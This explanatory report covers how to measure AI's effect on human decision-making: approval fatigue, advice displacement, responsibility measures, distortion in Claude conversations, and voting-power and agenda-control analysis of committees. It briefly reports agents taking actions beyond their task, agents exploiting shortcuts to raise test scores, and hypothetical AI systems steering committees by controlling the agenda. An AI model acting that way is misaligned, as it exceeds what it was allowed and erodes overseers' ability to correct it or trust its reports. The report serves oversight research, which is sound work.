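Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can be at level 1 if its developer makes it wait for instructions. The level therefore describes a design, which people may or may not use as the designer intended. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on this scale to document 30 widely used agents, but it relies on public information and didn't test the agents' behaviour, so it records only their stated autonomy.

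Levels 4 and 5 can be nearly impossible to tell apart in practice, because an approver who accepts whatever appears on the screen has the same effect on the outcome as an observer. Feng and colleagues warn of "meaningless rubber stamping", and note that if a level 4 agent can earn revenue after one simple approval, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no approval.

There is some evidence that this happens. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its programming agent accept 93 per cent of the requests for permission that it shows them. A high figure doesn't prove inattention, because a good agent would mostly propose acceptable things. More telling is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment in which one group wrote its own rules for when an agent had to ask. In that group,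 148 actions that overstepped the agent's task went ahead, and users had approved 133 of them. (This doesn't give the rate at which users approved overreach, since it leaves out the actions they blocked.)

People who approve an agent's requests don't necessarily agree with them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. One interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent continue with another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, which sell agents, named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a United States government consultation.

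Hsu and colleagues would therefore classify a system by its approval logs. In their scheme for banks, a deployment counts as one in which a person must approve every material action only if reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If reviewers accept proposals reflexively, the deployment moves up a tier, whatever the software's settings. They also suggest periodically inserting harmless but wrong proposals to see how many the reviewers catch. This is probably the best test available, though it can miss failures that come after someone spots a problem. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, another LessWrong post, observes that staff may correctly identify a problem and still respond slowly, or not at all for fear of liability.

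A system's stated autonomy can also exaggerate how much it does alone. Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and highly experienced users in over 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole, which may be better supervision.

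Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy by running an agent on a task with no human help, then adding help until it succeeds. This would show how much help the agent needs, not how much say its user has. An agent that could finish the job alone would score level 5 even if its actual user checked every step and rejected half.

### The indicators Kulveit and colleagues propose

Nobody can inspect every approval log in a society, so analysts rely on statistics that might change when people lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several.

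- Economic: labour's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP, as a category separate from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make; the amount AI systems spend unsupervised; and the distribution of wealth between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people.
- Cultural: the proportion of widely consumed content that AI systems mainly create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are; and changes in how culture spreads.
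- Political: the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it; the role of AI systems in legal processes, policymaking and security forces; and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposals of this kind don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, if everyone used AI to write all their code, they might just be getting more done.

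The objection is much stronger against some of these indicators than others, and strongest against the share of content that AI systems create. The post contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with one who prompts a system and picks from what comes back, but a count of finished pictures doesn't distinguish between them. Unsupervised spending is a better indicator because nobody chooses each purchase, but a household's direct debits are also unsupervised, and the household still controls its money.

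Democratic effectiveness is different because it concerns what people can do. If voters can no longer change policy, they have lost power whether or not AI adoption is high. But a coup or a corrupt court could also cause that loss, and legislation was growing complicated long before people could use AI to understand it. Neither the indicators that track AI nor those that come closest to establishing a loss of power can show on their own that AI caused one. An analyst needs at least one of each kind for the same institution over the same period.

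Adoption figures still give a rough upper limit on how many decisions an institution has handed to AI systems. A ministry can't have handed over many if it has no AI systems and its staff and suppliers use none.

The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews, self-reports, and tests of whether people can predict what a system will do. Self-reports look the weakest of these. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The paper also looked at a separate set of conversations that users had rated, and found that those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got more approval than average. If that pattern holds elsewhere, surveys would miss some of the people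 who had lost the most power.

### Why one index is a bad idea

One response to having so many imperfect measures is to combine them. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes an aggregate measure of AI-driven power, on the grounds that policymakers and others could understand it and track it over time. Those are real advantages, and ministers are more likely to read a single figure than a long list of them.

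But somebody has to choose the weights. A simple average of the purchasing agent's 99 per cent by count and 20 per cent by value gives it a share of about 59 per cent. If value got three times the weight of count, the figure would fall to about 40. A second company whose agent made 59 per cent of decisions by both count and value would score about the same as the first on the equal-weight index, although its agent would control most of the money. Publishing the weights would show readers the choice, but a high figure could still offset a low one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a single value between 0 and 1 for human agency as a conceptual shorthand, and concedes that this leaves open how influence is distributed among people and which decisions they can still contest.

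Companies could also manipulate their scores on an index. If regulators penalised a high score, the manufacturer could require an employee to click "approve" on all 990 orders and report that people made every decision. AI research already has a similar problem. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their test scores.

A profile, which reports several measures side by side, is harder to manipulate because a trick that improves one measure tends to show up in another. The 990 clicks would raise the manufacturer's share of human decisions, but the log would show an employee approving orders every two seconds and rejecting none. Hsu and colleagues designed a profile to assess whether banks' agents stay within set limits, and describe it as "not a scalar score". It also includes floors, which are conditions that a deployment must meet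 however well it does on average. For the manufacturer, a sensible floor might be that its staff can keep the factory supplied with packaging for a month with the agent switched off. If they can't, there is reason for concern even if the agent's share of total spending is low.

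## Measuring how far an AI system's advice decides a case

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 claims to decide. Its AI system reads each file and advises the officers to refuse 300 claims and approve the other 700. The officers refuse 285 of the 300 (95 per cent) and 14 of the 700 (2 per cent). The office's software logs the advice and the decisions, but it can't log how many of the same claims the officers would have refused without seeing the advice. Suppose they would have refused 180 of the 300 (60 per cent) and 70 of the 700 (10 per cent).

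Finding those last two percentages would take a real office some effort, but the arithmetic after that is easy.

### Dahl's measure

Dahl's number for the amount of power is a difference between two probabilities. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, a later article, restates it in roughly this form:

*M* = P(B does *x* if A does *w*) − P(B does *x* if A does not do *w*)

For the 300 claims, A is the system, *w* is its advice to refuse, B is the officer and *x* is the officer's refusal. *M* is 0.95 − 0.60, or 35 percentage points. For the 700 claims where the system advises approval, the officers approve 98 per cent with the advice and would have approved 90 per cent without it, so *M* is 8 points. *M* is the displacement, or how far the advice moves outcomes from the baseline.

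Dahl wanted a number so that he could compare power-holders. As an example, he ranked United States senators by their power over foreign policy and tax legislation. By the same method, the system has more than four times as much power over the officers when it advises refusal as when it advises approval, even though they almost always follow its advice in both cases.

### Displacement and the compliance weight

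The model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* splits a person's behaviour into two parts. With probability ε, the compliance weight, the person does what the advice says. Otherwise, they do what they would have done anyway. For the 300 claims, the share that the officers refuse is then

0.95 = ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 0.60

which gives an ε of 0.35 ÷ 0.40, or 0.875. One can get the same answer by counting claims. Left alone, the officers would have approved 120 of the 300, against the system's advice. With the advice in front of them they approve only 15, so the advice brought them round on 105 of the 120, which is 87.5 per cent. Of the 700, they would have refused 70 but refuse only 14. The advice brought them round on 56 of the 70, so ε is 0.80.

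Displacement is ε multiplied by the distance between the advice and the default. In general, this distance is the largest gap between an event's probability under the advice and its probability under the default. With only two possible outcomes, it is the gap between the refusal rates. The distance is 40 points for the 300 claims and 10 points for the 700, and multiplying by ε gives back the 35 and 8 points.

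| Measure | System advises refusal (300 claims) | System advises approval (700 claims) | All 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement the officers would reach without advice | 60% | 90% | 81% |
| Agreement rate with advice | 95% | 98% | 97.1% |
| Override rate | 5% | 2% | 2.9% |
| Displacement | 35 points | 8 points | 16.1 points |
| Compliance weight (ε) | 0.875 | 0.80 | about 0.85 |

The agreement rate is the highest figure because it counts every match between advice and decision, including the 180 refusals that the officers would have made anyway. Displacement excludes those. The compliance weight is higher than displacement because it covers only the claims on which the officers and the system would have differed. The officers usually followed the advice on those claims, but there were few of them among the 700, so the advice changed few decisions.

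Dahl's formula can produce either displacement or ε, depending on what "A does not do *w*" means. If the alternative to advising refusal is saying nothing, the formula gives displacement, which measures what this advice changed. If the alternative is advising approval of the same claims, and ε stays at 0.875, the officers would refuse only 0.125 × 0.60, or 7.5 per cent, of them. The difference between the two refusal rates, 95 and 7.5 per cent, is 87.5 points, which is ε. ε therefore measures how much the outcome depends on which advice the officers get.

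Displacement is the better measure of what the system did to claimants this year, while ε is more relevant to concerns about a faulty update or about who could tamper with the system. Suppose an update made the system advise refusal on 100 claims of a kind that officers alone would refuse 10 per cent of the time. At an ε of 0.875, officers would refuse about 89 of them. The real number would probably be lower, since officers might notice that the advice had become strange and follow it less. An ε estimated from sensible advice is a limited guide to how people treat absurd advice. ε may also grow as officers get used to the system.

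*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* acknowledges that the mixture also leaves out one response, in which advice informs a person's judgement without replacing it. A driver who gets an unexpected instruction to turn may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. An officer who sees advice to refuse may reread the bank statements, find income that the claimant didn't declare, and refuse for that reason. An analyst who has only the outcomes will count the officer as complying. If the officer instead writes to the claimant for another document, that action appears in neither column of the log.

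### How many outcomes changed

The advice adds 105 refusals among the 300 claims and removes 56 among the 700, so at least 161 claimants, or 16.1 per cent, get a different decision because of it. These changes partly cancel in the total, which rises only from 250 refusals without the advice to 299 with it. Comparing the totals would therefore suggest that the system had changed only about 5 per cent of outcomes.

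It is "at least" because the percentages don't show whether some officers moved against the advice. If some distrusted the system on certain claims and so approved 15 they would otherwise have refused, the advice changed 135 outcomes among the 300, not 105. The same reasoning gives a maximum of 84 among the 700, so the true share is between 16.1 and 21.9 per cent. The mixture model gives the lower figure because it assumes that nobody moves against the advice.

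### Why a low override rate proves little

An override rate needs no baseline, but three offices could each override 5 per cent of advice to refuse and be in entirely different situations.

- Officers who would have refused 95 per cent of the claims anyway: the displacement is zero.
- Officers who would have refused 60 per cent: the displacement is 35 points.
- Officers who would have refused 5 per cent: the displacement is 90 points, and the system decides nearly everything.

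A high override rate doesn't prove independence either. If officers would refuse 10 per cent of claims on their own but refuse 70 per cent when the system advises refusal, they override that advice three times in ten, yet it still moves outcomes by 60 points. Displacement can't exceed the agreement rate, so an office that overrides half of all advice can't have a displacement above 50 points. An override rate of 5 per cent is much less informative, because displacement could still be as high as 95 points.

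A change in the override rate is also ambiguous. If it falls from 20 per cent to 5 per cent over two years, the officers may have stopped checking, or the developer may have fixed the errors they used to catch.

### Finding the baseline

The cleanest way to learn what officers would do alone is to withhold the advice on a random selection of claims. The system still has to produce advice on those claims so that the analyst can sort them by it. The refusal rate among claims where the hidden advice was to refuse then estimates the missing 60 per cent.

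Small trials give imprecise estimates. If the office hid the advice on 150 of the 300 claims, the measured displacement would fall between about 26 and 44 points in 19 trials out of 20. If it hid the advice on only 30, the range would be about 17 to 53. Managers may be reluctant to hide the advice on more claims, particularly if they think claimants will suffer without it.

Officers also carry over what they have learned from the system. If it has been marking down self-employed claimants for a year, they may do the same on claims where they see no advice, and the trial will then understate how much the system has changed their decisions. Some may take extra care because they know the advice is missing. If the system also decides the order in which files arrive, it still has some influence when its recommendations are hidden. At best, the trial shows how today's staff decide without seeing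 the advice, rather than how the office decided before it bought the system.

The office could instead ask officers to record a decision before they see the advice, and then let them change it. This gives two decisions on the same claim, so the analyst can measure movement both towards and away from the advice instead of reporting only "at least 16.1 per cent". But the first decision may differ from the one the officer would have made alone. She may rush it because she knows help is coming. Once she has written it down, she may also defend it more stubbornly than a half-formed impression. The procedure also takes more time, and if the office normally shows the advice first, the result describes a procedure it doesn't use.

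Planting known errors is less disruptive. Hsu and colleagues suggest this test for banks and would intercept the errors before they could do harm, but their September 2026 draft has no results yet. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests much the same test.

Suppose the benefits office writes 50 dummy claims that plainly qualify and attaches advice to refuse them. The officers wrongly refuse 20, so they catch 60 per cent of the errors. If they would have approved all 50 without the advice, ε on these claims is 0.40. This is less than half of the 0.875 on real claims, presumably because the planted errors are easier to see. A high catch rate may therefore mean only that the test was too easy.

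An officer who misses a planted error may not be deferring to the advice, because they might have made the same mistake without it. If the officers would have wrongly refused 10 of the 50 claims without any advice, the advice is responsible for only 10 of the 20 mistakes, and ε falls to 0.25. To find out how many they would have refused, the office has to give the same dummy claims to some officers without advice, so planting errors doesn't entirely avoid the need for a baseline. The method also works only for claims with a known right answer, which excludes the borderline claims on which advice may matter most. Staff who know about the tests may also start looking for them, which could be good for claimants but would make the catch rate overstate how carefully people check when nobody is testing them.

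### Measuring the human share with information theory

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, approach the problem from the human side. They ask how much of the variation in decisions comes uniquely from the person. Their measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and a certain outcome has none. Where a system classifies a case and a person makes the final decision, their formula is

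responsibility = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

H(X) is the entropy of the person's decisions, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains, on average, when one knows the system's output. The ratio H(X|Y)/H(X) is zero if the output fully determines the decision and one if the two are independent.

In the benefits office, knowing only that officers refuse 29.9 per cent of claims leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about any one decision. Knowing the advice as well leaves about 0.185 bits. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the officers a responsibility of 21 per cent, although they have the final word on every claim. Results like this lead Douer and Meyer to call broad policies of keeping "humans in the loop" misleading, because an official can formally have a major role but contribute little to the outcome.

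The office can calculate this measure from its logs without a baseline, but that makes the result harder to interpret. If the officers had decided all 1,000 claims without seeing any advice, the same formula would put their share at 76 per cent, not 100. Officers and system use much the same evidence and often reach the same view, and the formula counts only the part of the officers' decisions that couldn't have been predicted from the system's output. Douer and Meyer designed it this way to measure the person's unique share. The 21 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the system is responsible for the other 79. The drop from 76 to 21 is more informative, but calculating it requires the missing baseline.

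The formula measures how unpredictable a decision is to someone who knows the advice, and both good judgement and carelessness can make a decision unpredictable. An officer who ignored the advice and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent, while one who always did the opposite of the advice would score zero, because anyone who knew the advice could predict her decision perfectly. The formula also relies on the underlying probabilities staying stable over time, and Douer and Meyer advise caution where they don't.

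An average doesn't show whether the advice decided a particular case. Of the 285 people whom the officers refused on the system's advice, between 105 and 120 would otherwise have got their money, so any one of the 285 can say only that there is a roughly 37 to 42 per cent chance that the advice made the difference. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, later developed measures for past events. Two of these concern a person's causal responsibility in a single interaction, which is closer to what a court or an appeal panel needs.

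### Experiments on following advice

People don't always follow a system as much as they should. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students inspect items from an imaginary factory. The items were rectangles, and defective ones tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how a system had classified each item, and the student then accepted or rejected it. Every student did 100 trials with a system that classified 87 per cent of items correctly and 100 with one that classified 69 per cent correctly. For half of the students, the lengths overlapped more, which made them worse at the task. Douer and Meyer then compared the students' measured responsibility with what the model predicts for someone who uses the system perfectly.

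| Student | System | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The model's predictions were close in most conditions. The exception was the less accurate students paired with the accurate system, who kept almost four times as much of the decision for themselves as they should have. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light. A larger human share is therefore not always better, and trying to maximise it in this case would have led to more mistakes.

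Ideally, people would follow good advice and reject bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment (the researchers fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance), examines the two separately. The AI system's advice drew on more than one type of data and was right 75 per cent of the time. The researchers varied how finely the system broke its advice down, whether it included a written explanation, and whether the parts of the advice agreed with one another. These changes affected how often people followed the advice, but didn't make them any better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

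People can override a system more often without overseeing it better. Suppose people follow all the advice of a system that is right in 75 cases out of 100, until a new screen design persuades them to override it in 20 of those 100 cases. If they pick the cases no better than chance, they will reject, on average, 15 correct recommendations and 5 wrong ones. In a yes-or-no task, their accuracy will fall from 75 per cent to 65. An analyst who knows which advice was right should therefore report two rates: how often people follow correct advice and how often they override incorrect advice.

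Other people follow advice too readily. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments that compared people who had access to AI advice with a group who didn't, which gives a baseline that most records lack. The advice was usually wrong. In the experiments that paid nothing for accuracy, people with the advice answered more questions but got only 27.5 per cent right, compared with 75.9 per cent for people without it. The people with advice also gave fewer correct answers in total, so it must have led some of them to give up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

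People with access to the advice also almost stopped declining to answer, although they remained free to do so. Similarly, a benefits officer who isn't sure about a claim can ask for more evidence or pass the file to a colleague, but a system that makes her feel sure may change the decision by leading her to skip that step. An analyst who sorts every claim into "refused" or "approved" will miss this influence. Adding a third category to the log, for claims that the officer put off or passed on, would help reveal it.

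It is unclear how far the result applies to ordinary work, since an employer would presumably stop using a system that was usually wrong. Feedback may partly explain the contrast with the factory experiment. Douer and Meyer's students learned after every trial whether they had been right, and gained or lost points accordingly. A benefits officer might not learn for months, if ever, that she had refused someone who qualified.

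### Advice in real conversations

Experiments can supply a baseline because the researchers control who gets advice. The advantage of studying ordinary use is that people are asking about their own lives. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, drew its 1.5 million conversations from consumer use of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Some of its researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

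They measure disempowerment rather than displacement. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone who cares about a forest but is short of time might ask an AI system to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't express what they think, their action doesn't fit their values, even though they understand the issue and could have written the comment themselves.

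Transcripts rarely show what a person really values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion, on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. For distortion of a person's actions, asking "should I send this now?" would be mild, while handing the AI many decisions in several areas of life would be severe. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable Claude model graded the rest.

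Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about healthcare and wellness, but under 1 per cent of those about software development, which accounted for around 40 per cent of use. The average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in conversations where people ask for personal advice.

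The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, and found them for beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, for actions in 0.018 per cent, and for value judgements in none. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached them through, often to partners or relatives, and many regretted it at once. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because people may regret taking advice without returning to say so, or may still hold a false belief and so feel no regret.

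The rates for severe potential could be too high or too low. The grading model came within one level of human graders more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale it could still do that and grade a moderate case as severe. Severe cases are so rare that even small errors matter. If the model wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, about two-thirds of the figure for beliefs. The screening step also missed roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers say that their figures aren't high-precision estimates, and that other companies' systems may give different results.

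The lack of a baseline is a deeper limit. Many users asked what to do and replied "perfect" to whatever came back, which is comparable to a 95 per cent agreement rate. One may have decided weeks earlier to end a relationship and only wanted help with the wording, while another may have had no such plan until Claude called her partner toxic. Their transcripts could look much the same, because the researchers couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

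The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards personal subjects doesn't fully explain this, because the rates also rose within those subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it continued over several months, and the mix of people who chose to leave ratings may have changed too. They don't attribute the increase to any single cause.

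## Measuring power in groups that decide together

Boards, cabinets, appeal courts and shareholders' meetings decide as groups, which makes it harder to measure how much an AI system's advice affects the outcome. A member of a five-person committee might vote as a system recommends for a year and never change a result, because the other four never split evenly. If two of her colleagues start doing the same, the system determines every result, however the other two vote.

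Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, has tools for measuring this.

### Decisive coalitions

Suppose five people sit on a city committee that approves or rejects building projects by majority vote. Any three who agree can decide the outcome, so they form a decisive coalition. More generally, a coalition is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the group ranks the two options the same way. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits this idea to the economist Kenneth Arrow.

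A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if any member left. A coalition of four is decisive but not minimal, because three members are enough. The committee has ten minimal decisive coalitions, one for each way of choosing three people from five.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) sets out a theorem that helps explain why majority rule is a natural starting point. With two options and an odd number of voters, it is the only rule that always picks one winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never makes an option lose because a voter has switched to it. An AI system can undermine the equal treatment of voters without any change to the rules. If Dina and Emil always vote as a system recommends, their ballots still count the same as everyone else's, but their own opinions no longer affect the result.

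### Moon and Boudreaux's model

In a RAND study, Moon and Boudreaux model the erosion of human agency in terms of decisive coalitions. They propose tracking how these coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They think these metrics suit many kinds of decision-making, which would let analysts compare changes across domains.

They identify three pathways by which AI reduces human agency.

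- Human disenfranchisement: fewer people take part in the decision. If the city cut its committee to Asha, Bruno and Chen because software now assessed the applications, a minimal coalition would shrink from three people to two, and there would be three such coalitions instead of ten.
- AI enfranchisement: AI systems gain decision-making power, which changes who is in the decisive coalitions. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, Boudreaux describes this as AI systems effectively becoming members of the deciding group. That seems to cover members who vote as a system tells them as well as systems with seats of their own.
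- AI agenda control: AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

The model has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux treat this state as the point of irreversibility and want institutions to monitor how far they are from it.

Mathematicians knew a similar structure long before anyone applied it to AI. Arrow wanted a procedure that could turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. It also had to respect unanimous preferences and rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two. Kirman and Sondermann showed that the decisive coalitions under such a procedure form an ultrafilter. So whenever the whole group is split in two, one part is decisive, and the overlap of any two decisive coalitions is also decisive. In a finite group, one can therefore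 keep dividing the decisive part until it contains only one person, who is a dictator.

Majority rule avoids this result. Asha, Bruno and Chen are decisive together, and so are Chen, Dina and Emil, but Chen, the only person in both coalitions, can't decide anything alone. However, with three or more options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which gives whoever controls the agenda a chance to influence the outcome.

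A single minimal coalition isn't in itself evidence that AI has taken power, since a human autocrat produces one too. Even a committee that requires unanimity has only one, because only the whole committee can approve a project. An analyst therefore has to consider the number of coalitions together with their size and membership.

### Counting pivotal votes

Listing coalitions soon becomes impractical, since a fifteen-member board that decides by majority has 6,435 minimal winning coalitions. Voting power indices summarise them in one number per member. *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) traces the theory to work by Penrose in 1946, Shapley and Shubik in 1954, and Banzhaf in 1965. A member's Banzhaf index is the share of possible combinations of votes in which she is pivotal, meaning she could change the result by changing her own vote.

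On the city committee, Asha is pivotal when the other four split two against two. Those four can vote in 16 ways, six of which are even splits, so her index is 6/16, or 3/8. The other members have the same index.

Now suppose Dina and Emil always follow an AI system's recommendations on projects. The system controls two votes, and Asha, Bruno and Chen have one each. The system's recommendation decides the outcome unless the three independent members all vote the same way, which happens in two of their eight possible combinations, so the system is pivotal in 3/4 of cases. Asha is pivotal only if Bruno and Chen both vote against the system's recommendation, which happens in 1/4 of cases. The same is true of Bruno and Chen. The four indices add up to 1½, and the system's is half of that.

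| Members who always follow the system | System is pivotal | Each independent member is pivotal | System's share of the total | Minimal coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 3/8 | 0% | Any three members |
| One | 3/8 | 3/8 | 20% | Any three of the system and the four independents |
| Two | 3/4 | 1/4 | 50% | The system with any one independent, or all three independents |
| Three | always | never | 100% | The system alone |

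The system's share is 20 per cent when one member defers to it, 50 per cent when two do and 100 per cent when three do. Moon and Boudreaux say that their metrics can detect this kind of nonlinear acceleration. Someone who only counted deferring members might not realise that the third adds more to the system's share than the first.

The shares understate what people have lost. When Dina and Emil start deferring, Asha's chance of being pivotal falls by a third, from 3/8 to 1/4, but her share of the total falls only from 1/5 to 1/6, because the total also shrinks, from 1⅞ to 1½. This is a numerical example of Bales's point that one party's gain needn't equal another's loss, and a good reason to report the raw probabilities as well as the shares.

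Disenfranchisement can raise the index for those who keep their vote. If the city instead removes Dina and Emil, each remaining member is pivotal half the time. Asha's power grows, although Dina and Emil lose all of theirs. An average over the remaining members would show an improvement.

The same method works where votes are unequal, as among shareholders. *Applications of Ultrafilters in Ergodic Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory* (2013) describes a general rule for two options, in which each voter has a weight and "yes" wins if the total weight of its voters exceeds a threshold. When Dina and Emil defer to the system, it has a weight of 2 and the others have 1 each, and any threshold between 2 and 3 gives the same results as the committee's vote.

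Whoever assigns the weights has to decide what counts as one member. Suppose the city gives the two seats to two AI agents that run on the same model and always vote alike. If an analyst counts them separately, there are the same ten minimal coalitions as before, and all members are equally powerful. If the analyst counts them as one member, there are four minimal coalitions, and that member is in three of them. The second count is right if the agents always agree, but an analyst can't tell whether they do from a list of seats.

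### Power without a vote

So far the committee has voted yes or no on one project at a time. With three or more options, somebody has to decide which ones members vote on and in what order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the standard example of a circle, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Applied to the three-person committee, it looks like this:

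- Asha prefers the library to the clinic, and the clinic to the bus route.
- Bruno prefers the clinic to the bus route, and the bus route to the library.
- Chen prefers the bus route to the library, and the library to the clinic.

Two of the three voters prefer the library to the clinic, two prefer the clinic to the bus route, and two prefer the bus route to the library. If an AI system sets the order of the votes, it can choose the winner.

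| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic against bus route | Clinic | Clinic against library | Library |
| Bus route against library | Bus route | Bus route against clinic | Clinic |
| Library against clinic | Library | Library against bus route | Bus route |

The system has no vote, so its Banzhaf index is zero, while each of the three members is pivotal half the time.

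Bruno could upset the first timetable by voting for the bus route at the start, although he prefers the clinic. The bus route would then win that vote and go on to beat the library, his last choice. But this foresight doesn't protect the committee from a system that expects it. If all three members vote this way, the three timetables still produce three different winners, so the system can pick a different timetable.

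Circles may be uncommon, since only 12 of the 216 ways three people can rank three options produce one. Real preferences aren't random, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Leaving an option out is a more dependable way to control the outcome, because it works even when everyone agrees. All three members might want the clinic most, but they can't choose it if the system's shortlist has only the library and the bus route. Boudreaux calls this kind of control practically invisible, since people wouldn't know about the options the AI system had excluded.

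Social choice theorists call a procedure non-imposed if every option would win under at least one set of preferences, and such a shortlist violates this property. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes treating a deployed AI system as a voting rule that turns people's preferences into outcomes, and measuring how far it satisfies properties like this one. If the city received ten bids and the system forwarded four, for example, the other six could not have won whatever the members wanted. An auditor could calculate this from the records if someone had kept all ten bids. The figure would still need a baseline, because a human clerk preparing for a short meeting would also have made a shortlist.

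A system can also influence the result by adding options. Suppose three of the original five members want to spend the money on a school and two want a car park, and the option with the most votes wins. The school wins three to two. If the system splits the school project into three separate bids and the school's supporters each choose a different one, the car park wins with two votes.

*Control for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* (2025) studies an organiser who adds or deletes parties to help a whole coalition win, and sometimes a favoured party within it. Some of these methods can't work, and others require solving a computationally hard problem. That difficulty does little to protect a committee with five members and a handful of bids, because a computer could try every possibility.

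An agenda setter who can make repeated proposals may get further. In the formal model in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), the setter's best proposal leaves nothing for any voter whose support it doesn't need. In an invented example, the five members each control a budget of £20,000, and the city asks an AI system to find savings that a majority will accept. Members vote for any proposal that doesn't cut their own budget any further.

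The system first proposes abolishing Dina's and Emil's budgets, and the other three members approve. It then proposes abolishing Bruno's and Chen's. Asha votes in favour, as do Dina and Emil, who no longer have budgets to lose. Finally, the system proposes abolishing Asha's, and the other four approve. All five members have now lost their entire budgets through fair majority votes.

### When some votes are likelier than others

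The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely. This assumption is reasonable for describing a set of rules before anyone knows what the members will think, but it can be badly wrong for a particular committee.

Suppose Dina and Emil defer to the system, and each of the three independent members approves 90 per cent of projects, independently of the others. All three agree with one another 73 per cent of the time, and in those cases the system cannot change the outcome. It is therefore pivotal in only 27 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent under the standard assumption.

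The standard index can also understate the system's power. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Voting Systems* (2023) examines voting bodies in which some members refuse to be in the same coalition, starting with a single hostile pair. Suppose Asha and Bruno are such a pair and always vote on opposite sides. One of them then always votes the same way as the system, which gives it three votes out of five on every project. The system decides everything with only two loyal followers, but the index still puts its power at 3/4. An analyst who has a record of past votes should therefore use it to estimate how often each pattern of votes occurs, though the estimates will be unreliable if the membership or the kind of project changes.

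Treating deference as all or nothing is probably a worse mistake, since few people follow a system every time. Suppose each of the five members follows the recommendation half the time (a compliance weight, ε, of 0.5) and otherwise votes by coin toss. Each member then agrees with the system 75 per cent of the time, but a majority agrees with it about 90 per cent of the time. Changing the recommendation from "reject" to "approve" raises the chance of approval from about 10 to about 90 per cent, a difference of 79 points before rounding.

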